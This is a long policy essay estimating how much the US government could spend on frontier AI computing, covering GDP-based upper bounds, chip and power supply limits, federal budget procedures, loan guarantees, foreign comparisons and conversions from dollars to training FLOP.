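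Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra also came close on how fast companies' willingness to spend would grow. The large error was in algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of each FLOP. Cotra assumed gains of about 30 percent a year, and the true rate was about 200 percent. No run has come near the 1 percent cap, so the cap remains untested. Faster algorithmic progress weakens one reason for spending close to the cap, since a government could reach a given level of ability with less money. However, rivals would have the same methods and might use them to go further.

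### The premises of the upper bound

The argument for an upper bound of this size has four premises:

- The government can outspend any company.
- Past projects mark the limit of what Congress will pay for.
- Officials would value AI as highly as their predecessors valued the bomb and the moon landing.
- The government can turn the money into computing.

Federal receipts of $5.4 trillion a year do not guarantee that the government can outspend every company. Carey put the private limit at $20 billion, close to the yearly research budgets of Amazon and Google in 2017, and Levin and Maas thought the private sector effectively could not afford an AI project the size of the Manhattan Project. Both underestimated what companies could spend. The Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion in 2026, or 2 percent of GDP. In January 2025 OpenAI and its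 partners announced Stargate with an initial $100 billion and a target of $500 billion within five years, according to Defense One (2025). President Trump took credit for organizing the venture but did not say what part the government would play.

The premise is still true if read literally. Several companies account for the $670 billion, and they use much of what it buys to serve customers. Divided among five companies, it would average $134 billion each, or 0.4 percent of GDP. A government willing to spend 1 percent would still outspend any of them, and it can borrow more cheaply. But the assumption that only a government could pay for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project no longer holds. The average large technology company may now be paying for one every year, and a government that spent the same share of GDP would be one large buyer among several.

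A more basic problem with treating past projects as the limit of political will is that their budgets show only what Congress paid, and it may have been willing to pay more. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP because that was what the bomb cost. Its leaders had nearly unlimited funding, and the War Department would probably have paid if the plants at Oak Ridge had cost twice as much. The project's share of GDP is therefore better evidence of the least the government would spend than of the most.

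Apollo is better evidence of a limit, because Congress and President Johnson gave NASA less than it asked for once its budget had peaked. That suggests a peacetime ceiling somewhat below 1 percent of GDP for a program with public support but no emergency behind it, though one case is weak evidence. The ceiling could also move quickly, and a limit based on what Congress would approve today would probably be out of date in a crisis. In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner recalls that officials were still dismissing COVID-19 in early March 2020, and that within weeks Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects the same sudden change over AI once the danger looks close.

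Levin and Maas give the most careful argument that officials might value AI as highly as the atomic bomb. Other large scientific projects had small budgets because the strategic stakes were low. The Human Genome Project cost the equivalent of $400 million a year, and the ITER fusion reactor was expected to average just under $2 billion a year. Military projects get more. The F-35 fighter will cost the United States about $16 billion a year over 60 years, although it only improves on earlier aircraft. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $12 million, less than the missiles and pilot's helmet for one F-35.

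But a government will pay for a sprint only if it thinks money can solve the remaining problems. Levin and Maas write that the United States could have spent 40 percent of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because scientists did not yet know what to build, though they did by 1942. Governments can also get this judgment wrong. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued what people would now call artificial general intelligence, long before anyone knew how to build it.

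In 2020, Levin and Maas doubted that AI had reached the point where a sprint would work, partly because no AI laboratory had raised even a few billion dollars a year, although the technology companies could have afforded it. That reason no longer applies. Investors now put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into data centers, evidently because they think more computing will bring results, and officials can see that spending.

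*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* raises a harder objection, which is that officials could think AI is as important as the bomb and still see no reason for a government project, because they could buy what they need. Private companies developed electricity, steel, explosives and computing, and still mostly supply them, although all four are essential to military power. The government is a customer, and often not the largest. It does not need to own an industry to keep secrets or stay ahead of other countries, and nationalizing one is expensive.

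I think this objection is right about the most likely course and does less damage to the upper bound. 

The historical comparison supports a high estimate of the value of AI, but not of the value of a government AI project. The government had to build its own atomic bombs because nobody sold them in 1942, whereas several companies sell access to frontier models today. The government might still want something that no company offers, such as a model trained on secret data or a computing cluster secure against foreign spies. It might also fear that companies will stop investing or refuse to sell. An upper bound has to allow for these cases even if they are unlikely.

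The last premise is that the government could turn this money into computing. A company can do so when it adds a few billion dollars to its orders, but a government that wanted several hundred billion dollars' worth of chips in a year would be competing for most of the world's supply, and much of its money could go into higher prices. CSET reported that shortages had already pushed graphics chips to two or three times their retail price in the early 2020s, when AI budgets were far smaller.

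*Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites estimates that the supply of leading-edge chips could grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. Forecast demand for 2030 is 80 million to 160 million of these chips, and production would have to grow by 72 to 96 percent a year from 2025 to meet it. Growth of 30 percent a year would multiply production by less than four over five years, while meeting demand would take a factor of 15 to 29. Growth of 100 percent a year would be enough, but that estimate assumes that every stage of the supply chain expands without friction.

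Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about chips and worries more about power. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could supply the trillion-dollar cluster with all of its leading-edge output for a year. The tighter limits are in advanced packaging, which connects chips to memory, and in the memory itself. Generating 100 gigawatts would take about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year. He concedes that supplying enough turbines to burn the gas would be harder. He blames permits, utility regulation and climate commitments for most of the delay.

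The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also projects that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, private money alone could pay for training runs that use about 1,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 did, within the expected limits of cost and hardware. So the premise holds if the government spends over several years and is willing to take chips that companies would otherwise have bought. It fails for a trillion dollars in a single year because, although the government could commit the money, chipmakers could not deliver the chips in time.

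### Limits of the economy, of politics and of supply

Three things limit federal spending on frontier AI computing: how much output the country can divert from other uses, how much Congress and the president will agree to divert, and how many chips and power plants anyone can buy by a given date, however much they offer.

| Limit | Best available measure | Rough size today | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
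| Economy | Defense spending in 1943–44 | More than $12 trillion a year | Economic growth |
| Politics | Peaks of the Manhattan Project and Apollo | $130 billion to $250 billion a year | War, a sudden fear of falling behind, or a loss of interest |
| Supply | Output of chips, memory and power equipment | Uncertain, and lower in the first years | New factories, export rules, a war over Taiwan |

The range from $100 billion to $1 trillion mainly reflects what is politically possible. Nothing in the economy stops the United States from spending 3 percent of GDP on computing, since it already spends more than that on interest. The lower part of the range comes from the shares of GDP that earlier Congresses accepted for a single technical goal. The highest such share is about 0.8 percent, and only if one counts all of NASA's outlays as Apollo. From there up to $1 trillion, the range has no similar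 precedent and rests on Aschenbrenner's price projection and the fact that governments have spent far more in emergencies.

CSET's projection shows why it is useful to consider the limits on money and chip supply separately. On the old trend, a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data center, running for three years, by December 2025. It would have cost all of GDP in June 2026 at the earliest. Even with ten times as many chips as CSET estimated, the supply would have lasted only until December 2026. A budget set as a share of GDP doesn't account for chip supply, so Congress could approve 1 percent of GDP and the agency in charge could still end the year with most of the money unspent.

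### How war or growth could break the range

War raises the political limit most. Situational Awareness reports that the United States borrowed more than 20 percent of GDP during the First World War and more than 60 percent during the Second, when Britain and Japan each borrowed more than 100 percent. In 2026, 60 percent of US GDP would be about $19 trillion. A government that thought it would lose a war without better AI could borrow that much, spend several times the range's upper limit of $1 trillion on AI computing, and still have most of the money left for the rest of the war.

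A government spending at wartime levels might have trouble finding chips to buy. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, and a war with China over the island is one of the more likely ways for the United States to reach that level of spending. Congress would then be willing to spend almost any amount at the same time as the supply of chips from Taiwan stopped. The government could take over chips that companies already own, but that wouldn't increase the total amount of computing. So I would not use wartime shares of GDP to estimate how much computing the government could get in a war.

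Growth caused by AI would also push the limit on spending above the range, because a limit set as a share of GDP rises with GDP. One percent of GDP will equal $1 trillion when the economy reaches $100 trillion, a little over three times its present size. At 3 percent growth a year, before inflation, that would take about 39 years. At 10 percent it would take 12 years, and at 30 percent less than four and a half. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a more extreme case, in which the leading AI country comes to produce more than all the others combined. It argues that this is possible, but only if that country makes a concerted effort to stop the technology from spreading.

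The government could not easily rely on such growth to fund the clusters, because it would need the money before the growth arrived. Lenders might advance the money if they were confident enough in the forecast. Carey described a related problem, that the trend of the 2010s could have continued beyond about a decade only if the economy itself had started growing tenfold a year. Growth is therefore more likely to raise the limit on a second or third generation of clusters than on the first.

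### A limit drawn from value

The estimates based on past projects all rely on what governments have been willing to pay. Another approach is to estimate how much would be worth paying. Cotra suggested doing this for a company by estimating how much a transformative model would add to the world economy, what share of that gain its developer could keep, and how much a rational firm would invest to get it. Aschenbrenner makes a rougher argument of this kind, that employers pay white-collar workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, so AI that did even a fraction of their work would earn back the cost of a trillion-dollar cluster.

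The clearest calculation based on value is of spending on safety, and it gives no figure for computing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much the United States should pay to make an AI catastrophe less likely. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that comes to $5,000 per person a year, or about 5 percent of GDP.

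That is the most the country should pay if the spending removes the whole risk. If it removes only half, the justified amount falls by half. Jones also uses a fuller model that allows for uncertainty about how well such spending works, and finds that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered, even giving no weight to future generations. At present GDP, 1 percent is $318 billion and 5 percent is $1.6 trillion, so the calculation would support spending from the middle of the range to well beyond its top.

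Jones also compares this with the US response to COVID-19. The country gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At the same value per life, avoiding that risk was worth $30,000 per person, or nearly half of GDP per person in 2020, so the calculation would have justified a far larger loss. Spending limits based on what avoiding a risk is worth tend to be high because they assume that the government is fully informed and that the measure works. Real governments seldom have that much information or confidence.

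Jones's percentages don't carry over to frontier computing, because money for safety research, better security or tests of dangerous models is supposed to reduce the risk, while money for larger clusters could increase it by bringing more capable models sooner or by pushing a rival government to do the same. Some computing would serve safety research, and a government might argue that its own project would be more careful than a company's, but it would have to show that before counting any of the benefit. A value-based limit for computing would need an estimate of the gains in income and security, minus the added risk and whatever companies would have built anyway. Companies already spend about 2 percent of GDP, so that last deduction could be most of the total.

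## What such sums would take from the federal budget

A government AI project that cost $100 billion a year would have taken 1.4 percent of federal outlays in fiscal 2026. At $1 trillion a year, it would have cost more than national defense, which came to $917 billion. *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (Burns, 2026) gives the Treasury's final figures for outlays, the deficit and defense. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects discretionary spending of $1.88 trillion, slightly more than the remainder calculated earlier from rounded totals. Four yearly costs compare with those figures as follows.

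| Yearly cost | Share of outlays | Share of discretionary spending | Relative to defense | Relative to the deficit | Similar in size to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1.4% | 5% | 11% | 5% | Discretionary budget of the Department of Health and Human Services |
| $200 billion ($1 trillion over five years) | 2.7% | 11% | 22% | 10% | Pay and benefits of military personnel |
| $300 billion | 4.1% | 16% | 33% | 15% | Department of Veterans Affairs |
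| $1 trillion | 13.5% | 53% | 109% | 50% | Medicare |

Standing laws already commit most federal outlays, so measuring a project as a share of total outlays makes it look more affordable than it is. Its share of discretionary spending is a better guide to what Congress would have to decide. By that measure, even a $100 billion program would be large, about the size of a major civilian department's yearly budget. A project costing $200 billion a year would exceed the discretionary budget of every department except Defense.

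If the government had borrowed the whole cost, a $100 billion project would have raised the 2026 deficit from $1.99 trillion to $2.09 trillion. A $1 trillion project would have raised it to $2.99 trillion, or 9.4 percent of GDP. That is more than the $2.77 trillion deficit in fiscal 2021, when the Treasury was still paying out pandemic relief.

### Where Congress could find the money

Congress would ordinarily fund such spending through the twelve appropriations bills that finance federal agencies each year. These bills normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so the majority party has to win over some of the minority. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had still not finished them two months into fiscal 2027. Senators expected to pass a continuing resolution instead, a stopgap law that keeps agencies at their existing funding levels,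 probably until February or March. If Congress misses the December 11 deadline, agencies will run out of money for the third time this year.

A stopgap law is a bad way to start an AI project because it continues existing funding levels, which for a new project are zero, and usually forbids agencies to begin new programs. Congress can write in exceptions, known as anomalies. The White House has asked for extra money for Golden Dome, its missile defense program, in the next stopgap, and it could request money for an AI project in the same way.

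Annual spending bills can still grow quickly when their purpose has strong support. The president asked for $1.15 trillion in discretionary defense funding for 2027, which CBO calculates is $251 billion, or 28 percent, more than Congress provided for 2026. In November, Senate appropriators responded with a $1.1 trillion Pentagon bill, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). That is roughly $200 billion more than defense received for 2026, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same programs. If the bill passes, Congress will have added a sum from the lower part of the range in a single year. But a new computing agency would start without the contractors and bases that the armed forces have in nearly every state.

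Congress can also pass a supplemental bill outside the yearly cycle and designate the money as an emergency requirement. The designation exempts the money from any legal limits on spending that year, but the bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate. For fiscal 2025, lawmakers provided about $127 billion in new emergency funding, nearly all of it for civilian purposes, so $100 billion would not be unusual for one year. Emergency bills can also fund several years at once. The 2021 infrastructure law provided emergency money for each year from 2022 to 2026, including $64 billion for 2026. A later Congress can take such money back, and the president has proposed canceling $20 billion from that law in 2027.

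Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a tax and spending bill by a simple majority instead of needing 60 votes. The House and Senate must first adopt a budget resolution, which tells committees how much they may add to or take from the deficit. Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a reconciliation bill could pay for chips but probably could not set rules for who may use the models trained on them.

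Both parties once used reconciliation mainly for taxes and benefits, but it now also pays for things that yearly appropriations used to cover. A reconciliation act passed in 2025 supplied $113 billion of the Pentagon's $961 billion request for 2026, according to CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request* (2026). Another, in June 2026, gave $70 billion to the border and immigration agencies.

The president's request for another $350 billion for defense through reconciliation is the closest test so far of whether Congress would pay for something like a government AI project. The money is mainly for the defense industry and new technology, especially drones and AI infrastructure. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, reports that House Republicans offered only $60 billion for defense in July, and that the House adopted the budget resolution containing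 it by two votes. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections, in which Democrats won control of the next Congress.

On November 12, President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion defense package before January. Republican support was uncertain, and some Pentagon officials were already working with committees on a smaller budget, according to *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill was "not going to happen". Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of it into their regular bill. The president's party controlled both chambers and the country was at war with Iran, yet Congress would not approve a one-time sum of $350 billion. A project costing $300 billion every year would need much more support, or a different kind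 of emergency.

The request also shows how slowly the government spends money on equipment. If Congress approved all $350 billion, CBO expects the Pentagon would spend only $15 billion in 2027, $102 billion in 2028 and a peak of $113 billion in 2029, leaving about a third unspent after three years. An AI project might move faster, since companies already make the chips it would buy. But if it followed the same pattern, Congress would have to approve about $3.1 trillion at once for spending to reach $1 trillion in any single year.

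Under any of these procedures, the government would still have to find the cash, and with a deficit of nearly $2 trillion, it usually borrows. At an interest rate of 5 percent, borrowing $1 trillion would add $50 billion a year to the government's interest payments. Borrowing $1 trillion every year for five years would, by the end, add $250 billion a year, about a quarter of what the government now pays in interest.

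If the government borrowed to buy chips, it would keep paying interest after they wore out. The president's 2027 budget shows how interest builds up when spending comes early and savings come late. CBO estimates that its proposals would add $782 billion to outlays over the first five years, then save most of that over the next five, for a net increase of $219 billion. The interest would come to $234 billion, more than the net increase itself, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget*.

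Heavy borrowing also raises the interest rate on other federal debt. CBO's rule of thumb is that rates rise by about 0.02 percentage points when debt grows by 1 percent of GDP. An extra $1 trillion would raise them by about 0.06 points, which would eventually cost another $20 billion a year on the $32 trillion the government owes to outside lenders. Investors may react more strongly than the rule implies. In October 2026 the yields on 10-year and 30-year Treasury bonds reached their highest in 24 years. *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026* (Harring, 2026) attributes part of bond traders' anxiety to the rising cost of the debt. Investors would probably lend the government an extra $1 trillion in a single year, but it is less certain that they would do so every year without demanding much higher rates.

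Cuts to nondefense discretionary spending could pay for a $100 billion project but not a $1 trillion one. The whole category came to about $996 billion in CBO's 2026 projection, so even eliminating it, including all national parks, federal prisons, veterans' hospitals and air traffic control towers, would fall slightly short of $1 trillion. Freeing up $100 billion would mean cutting the category by about a tenth. The president's 2027 budget proposes a reduction of $136 billion, but $89 billion of that comes from lower emergency funding, mostly because the infrastructure law's money runs out. Regular programs would lose $47 billion, less than half of the $100 billion needed, and Congress has often rejected such cuts.

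Larger sums would have to come from cutting benefits such as Medicare or raising taxes. Individual income taxes were expected to bring in about $2.75 trillion in 2026. To raise an extra $100 billion, people would have to pay about 4 percent more in income tax, and to raise an extra $1 trillion, 36 percent more.

### How fast Congress has moved in the past

Congress has approved far larger sums than a $100 billion AI project within weeks, but only after serious harm had begun.

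| Law | What set it off | Time to passage | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue, 2008 | Failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers | 18 days | $700 billion |
| CARES Act, 2020 | COVID-19 pandemic | 16 days after the WHO declared a pandemic | About $2.2 trillion |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | Chip shortages and competition with China | 26 months after the first bill | $52.7 billion, plus a tax credit |

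Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page rescue proposal. The House voted the rescue down on September 29, and stock prices fell about 7 percent that day. Both chambers had passed a revised bill by October 3, and the Treasury had put more than $100 billion into large banks by the end of October. In 2020 the Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0, and households began receiving relief payments less than three weeks after the president signed it.

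The CHIPS Act, which pays companies to build chip factories in the United States, is the better guide for an AI project that begins without a disaster. Members of both parties supported it, and a chip shortage had already stopped production at car factories. But lawmakers still took more than two years to agree on the money, and the Commerce Department took another two to complete its first award. The money was spread over five years and averaged little more than $10 billion a year.

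A frightening event might not do as much to win funding for an AI project as the bank failures did for the 2008 rescue. Money was the obvious remedy in 2008, when banks lacked capital, and in 2020, when households lacked income. If an AI system caused a disaster, some members of Congress would want to build a better one under government control, while others would want to pay for defenses or restrict the technology. Congress might spend several hundred billion dollars and put little of it into frontier computing. It would be more likely to fund chips if it learned that China had overtaken the United States in AI.

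### Paying through guarantees, contracts and taxes

The bank rescue cost much less than its headline figure of $700 billion. The Treasury paid out about $440 billion, mostly to buy shares and make loans, and recovered nearly all of it. CBO later put the final cost at about $31 billion. Guarantees for AI companies could likewise support a large sum at a small recorded cost.

Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, an agency that guarantees a loan estimates its costs over the life of the loan. It adds up what it expects to pay lenders when borrowers default, subtracts fees and what it expects to recover, and converts the result to today's value using the interest rate on Treasury debt. Congress has to appropriate that amount before the agency can issue the guarantee.

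Suppose the government guarantees $100 billion of loans for data centers. It expects a tenth of the loans to default, and to recover half of what those borrowers owe by selling their chips and buildings. Ignoring the adjustment to today's value, the expected loss is $5 billion. If borrowers pay a fee of 1 percent, the government collects $1 billion, and Congress has to appropriate the other $4 billion. Each dollar appropriated supports $25 of construction, so $40 billion, or about 2 percent of one year's discretionary spending, would support $1 trillion.

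The small appropriation would cover the guarantee's cost only if losses were no higher than estimated. If 40 percent of the loans defaulted and the government recovered only a quarter of the defaulted amount, it would lose $30 billion before fees, and the guarantee would cost $25 billion more than Congress had set aside. The Treasury would pay the difference without a new vote, because the 1990 law gives it permanent authority. Revisions to loan costs can be very large. In 2025, changes to the student loan program lowered the deficit through a one-time $131 billion reduction in recorded outlays, based on expected future payments, according to The Fiscal Times (2025). Larger than expected losses on loans to AI companies would raise the deficit.

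Chips are also poor collateral. If they lose their value evenly over four years and make up 80 percent of a data center's cost, the center is worth at most 60 percent of its original cost after two years and 40 percent after three. A default would probably come when demand for computing had fallen, so a sale might bring in much less. Using the Treasury's interest rate to estimate the cost of guarantees also makes them look cheaper than they are, since a private insurer would charge extra for losses that tend to come in a recession. For the 2008 rescue, Congress told the budget agencies to include that charge, and it could do the same for AI.

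The budget treats a direct loan in nearly the same way, except that the Treasury has to borrow the money it lends. Federal debt would rise by the full $100 billion, but the deficit only by the expected loss. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit group that studies technological competition with China, wants a permanent institution for such lending. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, proposes a national infrastructure bank that would offer low-interest loans, guarantees and equity investments to large AI projects. The memo argues that the bank would attract private capital and rely less on limited federal funds, but does not say how large the bank should be or who would absorb its losses.

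With a purchase commitment, the government instead promises to buy computing time, and a company can use the signed contract to borrow money and build a cluster. But agencies generally cannot promise money that Congress has not appropriated. A five-year contract for $20 billion of computing a year would normally require Congress to appropriate $100 billion at the start. If Congress authorizes a multiyear contract, the agency needs funding only for each year's payment and, usually, the cancellation fee.

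Leasing a cluster could avoid the problem only if the lease met the White House budget office's rules against disguising a purchase as a lease. One rule is that a lease must not run for more than 75 percent of an asset's useful life, which is three years for chips that last four. If the government leased a cluster for longer, it would have to record the cost at the start, as though it had bought the chips.

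Tax relief reduces receipts, so it never appears as spending. It also needs no yearly vote, so a company can count on it for longer than on a grant. Its main weakness is that the government pays for projects that companies would have built anyway. The CHIPS Act gave chip factories a tax credit worth 25 percent of their investment. If Congress offered the same credit for the $670 billion that the largest technology companies are spending this year, the government would lose about $168 billion in revenue even if those companies ordered no additional chips.

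Some evidence also suggests that taxes are not what holds companies back. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), models the construction, equipment, power, taxes and revenue of a 100-megawatt (0.1-gigawatt) data center over twelve years. It values a typical US center at about $10 billion. Losing the usual state tax incentives would reduce that value by $338 million. Losing the federal rule that lets companies deduct equipment costs immediately would reduce it by only $61 million, since companies could still deduct the same amount later. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by $441 million, and opening a year late would reduce it by $543 million.

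Delay is expensive because the center could earn nearly $200 million a month at current prices. A late center still earns most of that money eventually, but in the meantime its owner pays interest and competitors train better models. The government would have to pay a company about $5.4 billion per gigawatt to compensate for a one-year delay. It could get the same result at almost no cost to the budget by approving permits and grid connections a year sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore advise governments to remove such obstacles rather than spend scarce public money on a profitable industry.

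The advice is persuasive for a government that wants companies to build in its country. The exact figures are less reliable, because much of the data is private and a 100-megawatt center is too small for training frontier models. The model also covers only centers that make money from customers. A government would still have to fund a cluster for secret military work, or any plan for far more computing than customers would pay for.

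### Gladstone AI's argument for sharing the cost

Harris and Harris (2025), whose company Gladstone AI studies the national security risks of AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. They want a national project mainly because they believe China can steal from and sabotage the private laboratories, but they doubt that the government could pay for all of it and propose that it split the cost with investors. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. Harris and Harris call this "almost 20%" of federal discretionary spending and expect a secure project to cost significantly more.

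The percentage is too high. Discretionary outlays in fiscal 2025 were $1.87 trillion, so $300 billion was 16 percent. The error does not weaken the argument, because private spending has since more than doubled. The largest companies are spending $670 billion in 2026. To replace that, the government would need a sum equal to 36 percent of discretionary spending, or more than two-thirds of the defense budget.

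Harris and Harris also point out that a project starting now would have to use companies, equipment and staff that investors have already paid for, and those investors expect a return. They suggest letting the project sell any model it can sell securely and pass the profits to the original investors. If several laboratories merged into the project, it might divide the revenue according to what each was worth at the time. They acknowledge that this could give the companies too much influence over the officials who regulate them. Tax advantages could attract more money if the project needed it. The government would pay directly for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which they think private investors have little reason to fund.

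The plan would reduce the cost to the budget but create a conflict between secrecy and profit. If investors paid for $300 billion of chips that last four years, the project would have to earn $75 billion a year just to return their money. That income would have to come from released models, but the most capable ones might be too dangerous or too useful to the military to sell. The government would then face pressure to release more models or compensate the investors itself.

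The proposal with the fewest drawbacks is "no-year funding", which an agency can keep until it is spent. Harris and Harris argue that a project of this kind cannot have its funding frozen by a stopgap law every year. Their description of ordinary funding as money that an agency must use within the year or lose is too simple, because the Pentagon usually has two years to commit research money and three for equipment. They say no-year funding is hard to get because Congress gives up some of its control. But the Department of Energy, which they consider the most likely home for the project, already receives much of its money on these terms.

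No-year funding would let the project keep signing contracts and paying suppliers during a shutdown, as long as it had money left. It would not guarantee the next installment, and Congress could still cancel whatever remained. A project that needed $300 billion over three years would be safest if Congress provided all of it in the first year, but that would also be the hardest option to get through Congress.

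Harris and Harris think Congress could approve an unprecedented sum, but probably only after AI had shown abilities that made it look like a weapon of mass destruction. They fear that would be too late to build a secure project. The history of emergency spending supports their view for the larger sums. The bank rescue and pandemic relief followed visible disasters, and the $350 billion defense request stalled without one. They are probably too pessimistic about sums closer to $100 billion, since Congress gave the Pentagon more than that in the 2025 reconciliation act without a sudden shock.

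### China, Germany and the United Kingdom

One percent of GDP would be about 1.4 trillion yuan a year in China, €45 billion in Germany and £30 billion in the United Kingdom. China's best-known pledge came in January 2025, when the state-owned Bank of China offered 1 trillion yuan in loans and other financing over five years. That is roughly 0.14 percent of GDP a year, and borrowers must repay much of it. Harris and Harris value the pledge at $275 billion by adjusting for lower Chinese prices, but it is about $137 billion at the ordinary exchange rate, which is more appropriate for imported chips. Germany's national AI strategy had a budget of €5 billion for 2018 to 2025, after an increase in 2020. This is about a ninth of what 1 percent of GDP would provide in a single year. Germany can also draw on European Union programs, but as of June 2026 construction had not begun on any of the large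 computing clusters that the EU had announced more than a year earlier. Of the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared, Germany took the longest to bring a data center into operation. The British government set aside £2 billion for its AI plan in the spending review of June 2025, about a fifteenth of what 1 percent of GDP would provide in a year.

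## How much computing the money would buy

Berg and Ho estimate that the US government could have completed a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it had spent $244 billion a year on frontier computing for three years from mid-2025. That annual spending would match NASA's peak share of GDP, and the run would be about 300 times as large as Grok 3's.

### From dollars to FLOP

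The estimate is a chain of multiplications.

| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| One year's spending | | $244 billion |
| Share that buys hardware | × 0.8 | $195 billion |
| Three years of purchases at improving prices | × 3.99 | $779 billion at 2025 prices |
| Operations per second for each dollar | × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Seconds in 100 days | × 8.64 million | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
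| Utilization | × 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Lower numerical precision | × 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The 80 percent hardware share may be too high. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the infrastructure that powers the chips to cost about 40 percent as much as the chips by 2030. Chips would then take about 70 percent of the budget, and the run would be about a tenth smaller.

The factor of 3.99 combines three years of purchases. If computing per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, as assumed, the second year's money buys 1.3 times as much as the first year's, and the third year's buys 1.69 times as much. Spending all $732 billion in the first year would buy a quarter less computing. Newer data from Epoch AI show faster improvement, about 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, which would raise the result to 1.4 × 10²⁹. But computing per dollar improved by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then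 roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

At 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar, the project would have the computing power of about 17 million H100s. All the chips would work on one training run for 100 days. That length is a choice, and a 200-day run on the same chips would use twice as much computing. In a 2024 study, Epoch considered runs of two to nine months and thought developers were unlikely to go beyond a year, because better methods would appear during the run.

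Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so 40 percent is a normal rate. That rate may be harder to reach on a cluster many times larger than any that exists.

The last factor is how many bits the chips use for each number. The figure for computing per dollar assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of training. Developers can't count on many more gains of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the usual formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

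The spending in Berg and Ho's estimate would continue after the run began. A 100-day run ending in December 2027 has to start in September, but three years of spending from July 2025, when they published the estimate, would last until July 2028. The chips bought in the last nine months would arrive too late, and without them the run would be about a third smaller, at 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### The same calculation at newer prices

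Berg and Ho allow $45,000 per H100. The chip itself costs $26,000 in Epoch's price series, which ends in late 2025. That leaves $19,000 for servers, networking and similar equipment. By late 2025, more than half of all spending on AI chips was going to Nvidia's GB300, which does 2.33 times as much computing per dollar as the H100.

If the other equipment's cost per unit of computing falls as fast as the chip's, each hardware dollar buys 2.33 times as much computing as Berg and Ho assumed. If it doesn't fall at all, each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much. The table gives both results and keeps every other factor the same.

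| Spending per year, for three years | FLOP at Berg and Ho's prices | FLOP if only chips get cheaper | FLOP if all hardware gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁸ | 7.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| $244 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 2.8 × 10²⁹ |
| $1 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁹ | 7.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 × 10³⁰ |

At the newest prices, $100 billion a year buys almost as much computing as $244 billion did in the original estimate. The right-hand column is probably somewhat optimistic because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns, chip prices leave out the substantial costs of servers, clusters and buildings. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, also suggests smaller savings. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated its cost at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each with buildings included, compared with Berg and Ho's $56,000 on the same basis. But New Carlisle uses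 Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which need far more power and building space than Nvidia's latest chips for the same computing.

At the price Google pays, its TPU v6e chip does 5.9 times as much computing per dollar as an Nvidia H100, because Google designs the chip itself and pays only its manufacturing partners. A government that ordered from Nvidia would also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

The bottom row is also hypothetical because, at these prices, $1 trillion would pay for 27 million to 41 million H100-equivalents in its first year, when total worldwide sales in 2026 were probably about 33 million.

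### Pooling the chips that companies already have

Berg and Ho's second method starts from the supply of chips. They valued the AI hardware in the United States in mid-2025 at $99 billion, based on Nvidia's data-center revenue and the US share of world AI computing. They expected Americans to spend another $230 billion a year on average. If the government gathered most of this hardware into one project, the project would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

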